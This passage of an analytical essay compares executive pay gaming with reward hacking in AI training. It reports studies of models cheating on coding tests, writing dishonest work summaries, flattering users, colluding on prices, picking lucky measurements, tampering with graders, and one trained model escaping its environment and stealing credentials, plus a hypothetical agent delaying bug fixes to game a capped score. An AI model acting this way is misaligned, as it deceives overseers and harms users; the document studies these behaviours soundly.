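An executive can quit, so a board has to offer a contract worth accepting and pay extra for any risk in it. This constraint doesn't apply to a policy, which can't leave. A policy also isn't risk-averse, so it lacks that reason to balance its efforts, and this is partly why randomizing the formula's weights works differently in training. A fixed salary has no counterpart under GRPO, because adding 10 points to every response's reward raises the group's average by 10 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

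Economists favor weak incentives partly because strong ones expose workers to luck, and these differences remove that reason. Their other reason still applies, because a strong incentive can also displace good work that nobody measures. A language model has useful habits before reinforcement learning begins. Mahmoud and colleagues' original medical model, for example, gave concise answers. Stopping training early, or penalizing movement away from the original model, can protect habits that the reward leaves out.

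Executives also know things about the business that the board doesn't. A developer is at less of a disadvantage when a model answers mathematics problems, because the developer can check the answers and sample the same prompt a thousand times. The comparison with executives is closer when a model works for hours on a computer, because the model may handle files and test results that the grader never sees.

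Executives who break the rules can be sued or go to prison, while a model faces only what developers build into its training and instructions. Instructions alone can be a weak deterrent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a 2025 test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which adding "Please do not reward hack" to the prompt reduced the rate of cheating only from 80% to 70%. Asking for methods that the task's designer had likely intended raised the rate to 95%.

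An instruction not to cheat worked better on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than on the older Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, the instruction cut the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*. Penalties during training are stronger than instructions, but Rogero notes that penalizing the gaming that developers detect can also teach a model to hide it.

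### Gaming without a plan

Healy's manager knows the bonus formula and works out how to profit from it. A trained model can game a formula without doing either, as with the short guesses described earlier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. It could do so out of habit, without reasoning about the reward.

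Some models seem to act on beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary way. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. If the first copy uses the compact style much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's.

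They tested OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a training run, before any safety training. The difference between the copies tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average difference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for a version that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to reward hack.

The results also extended beyond coding style. In one test, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in an early one.

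These experiments show that beliefs about the grader can affect behaviour, but they don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also tested o3 before its safety training, so users may see less of this behaviour. The economic models become more relevant as training produces AI models that respond to their beliefs about the score. Such an AI model might game a formula it has only read about, without first finding the shortcut by chance.

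### Accruals need a second period

A manager shifts accruals because earnings that are worth nothing to him this year may raise next year's bonus. A trained model can do the same only if its score links one period to another. In much of the training described so far, there is no such link because each response receives its own single reward. Both *Poly-EPO* (2026) and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describe rewarding responses this way as common.

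Longer tasks could supply the link. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software, and its score each week is the number of bugs it fixes, up to a cap of 10. It could fix 14 bugs this week and expects to find only six next week:

| What the agent does | Score in week 1 | Score in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes all 14 bugs at once | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Leaves four bugs for next week | 10 | 10 | 20 |

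If training treats each week as a separate task, both choices earn 10 points in the first week, so training doesn't reinforce the delay. If training rewards the total across weeks, the agent has the same incentive to delay as Healy's manager, and users have to live with four bugs for an extra week. Removing the cap, as Jensen recommended for bonuses, eliminates that incentive.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, managers smooth earnings because the board may dismiss them after a bad year. A developer who replaced an AI agent whenever its latest results fell would create a similar threat. But the agent would learn to smooth its results only if training rewarded it for staying in use, or if it already planned to stay in use.

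Moving targets are common in training, but they don't necessarily produce a ratchet effect. Under GRPO, the same correct answer gets an advantage of +2 when 20% of the group's answers are correct and only +0.5 when 80% are. A manager whose target rose like this would have a reason to hold back. The GRPO update, however, treats the current group's average as fixed and includes no reward for keeping later averages low, so it doesn't train the policy to underperform. The same reasoning applies to the adaptive weights in Yuan and colleagues' method, which also respond to past results.

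A model could still hold back if it cared about reward in later tasks and understood how training worked. The most relevant evidence is in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. But the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task.

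This counts against the idea that heavy reward hacking naturally leads to planning across tasks, but the result is for only one model. The researchers also warn that its misalignment was very hard to see in ordinary behavioural tests. In no well-known experiment from 2025 or 2026 did a language model learn to shift results between scored periods, smooth them, or hold back to keep a target low. Researchers could test for shifting fairly easily, with a task like the one about software bugs.

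Tests of long tasks have produced other behaviour familiar from business. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation where the previous best was $5,478. It colluded on prices and made false claims during the simulation, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). Only the total seems to count here, so the model would gain nothing by moving profit from one month to another.

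Real earnings management carries over much more easily because it can work within a single period. An executive who cuts research gives up something valuable that this year's formula doesn't count. The small models that stopped reasoning to satisfy a length reward did much the same.

### Timing needs control over what the evaluator sees

An executive can time a disclosure without changing the news, but he needs some control over when investors learn it. A model that gives one answer to one prompt has no such control, but an agent that runs its own experiments can often decide which results to report and when to stop.

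*Reward Hacking* describes the closest example, in which Claude Mythos Preview ran the same code repeatedly to try to get a lucky measurement. If a program's measured speed varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of ten runs will look about 7.7% faster than the average, although the program hasn't changed. Picking the best run resembles backdating more than timing the news, because the choice comes after the results are known. As with the two-day reporting rule, the remedy is to remove the chance to choose afterwards. A grader can do this by running the program itself and ignoring the agent's measurements.

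Models can also give evaluators a misleading account of their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blogger's notes on another Anthropic report, describes a model that left something out while apparently recognizing that this was deceptive.

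These cases show that models can exploit control over what an evaluator sees. They come from tests, so they don't show that a combined reward taught the behaviour. There is also no well-known case of a model holding back good news until a date that would raise its score, which would be the direct equivalent of what Yermack, Aboody and Kasznik studied.

Some executives influence the formula that sets their pay, and AI models can do something similar in two ways. They can tamper with the grader, which Qi and colleagues' model would do. They can also please the people whose opinions enter the score, much as a chief executive might win over the board.

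### What the laboratories report

The controlled experiments on combined rewards used models with up to about 32 billion parameters. For leading commercial models, the most useful evidence is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

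OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the model's flattery. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor check because flattery raises approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

This looks like redirection in a commercial product. A new measure added useful information about bad answers but also rewarded agreeable ones. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights or compare the results with a run that left out the new signal, so it supports the findings of the smaller experiments but doesn't confirm them.

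Published gaming rates can't settle the question either, because they come from very different tests. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one coding test. Cursor, a coding software company, used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different test. That model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known fixes that Opus had retrieved instead of working out. Neither figure measures how much of the cheating came from combining rewards.

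Larger models may avoid some of the failures in the small experiments, but they can also find exploits that a small model would never produce. Rogero's comparison of benchmarks does not settle which effect is stronger. Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models, but they hacked less on SpecBench.

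The table sets out what each executive behaviour requires and how much evidence there is for a counterpart in AI.

| Behaviour | Condition | Counterpart in training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the easiest measure | Several measures in one score, with one easier to raise | The policy learns the shortcut that it samples most readily | Strong for models of up to about 32 billion parameters; OpenAI's account of flattery suggests the same for a commercial model |
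| Real earnings management | The score leaves out or underweights something valuable | The policy drops reasoning, accuracy or concision to gain points elsewhere | Strong in small models |
| Shifting accruals | A score that links periods, with a threshold, cap or bend | An agent delays work in a long task with separately capped stages | No well-known experiment; the incentive is clear in theory |
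| Smoothing and holding back | Later targets or survival depend on past results, and the agent plans for this | A model underperforms now to gain reward in later tasks | No well-known example; Qi and colleagues found no reward seeking beyond the task in one large model |
| Timing disclosures | Control over what the evaluator sees, and when | An agent repeats measurements or reports its work selectively | A few cases of selective reporting in tests; no well-known case of delaying news |
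| Influencing the formula | Access to the people or systems that set the score | A model tampers with its grader or flatters the people who rate it | Moderate; tampering in tests, and one company's account of flattery |
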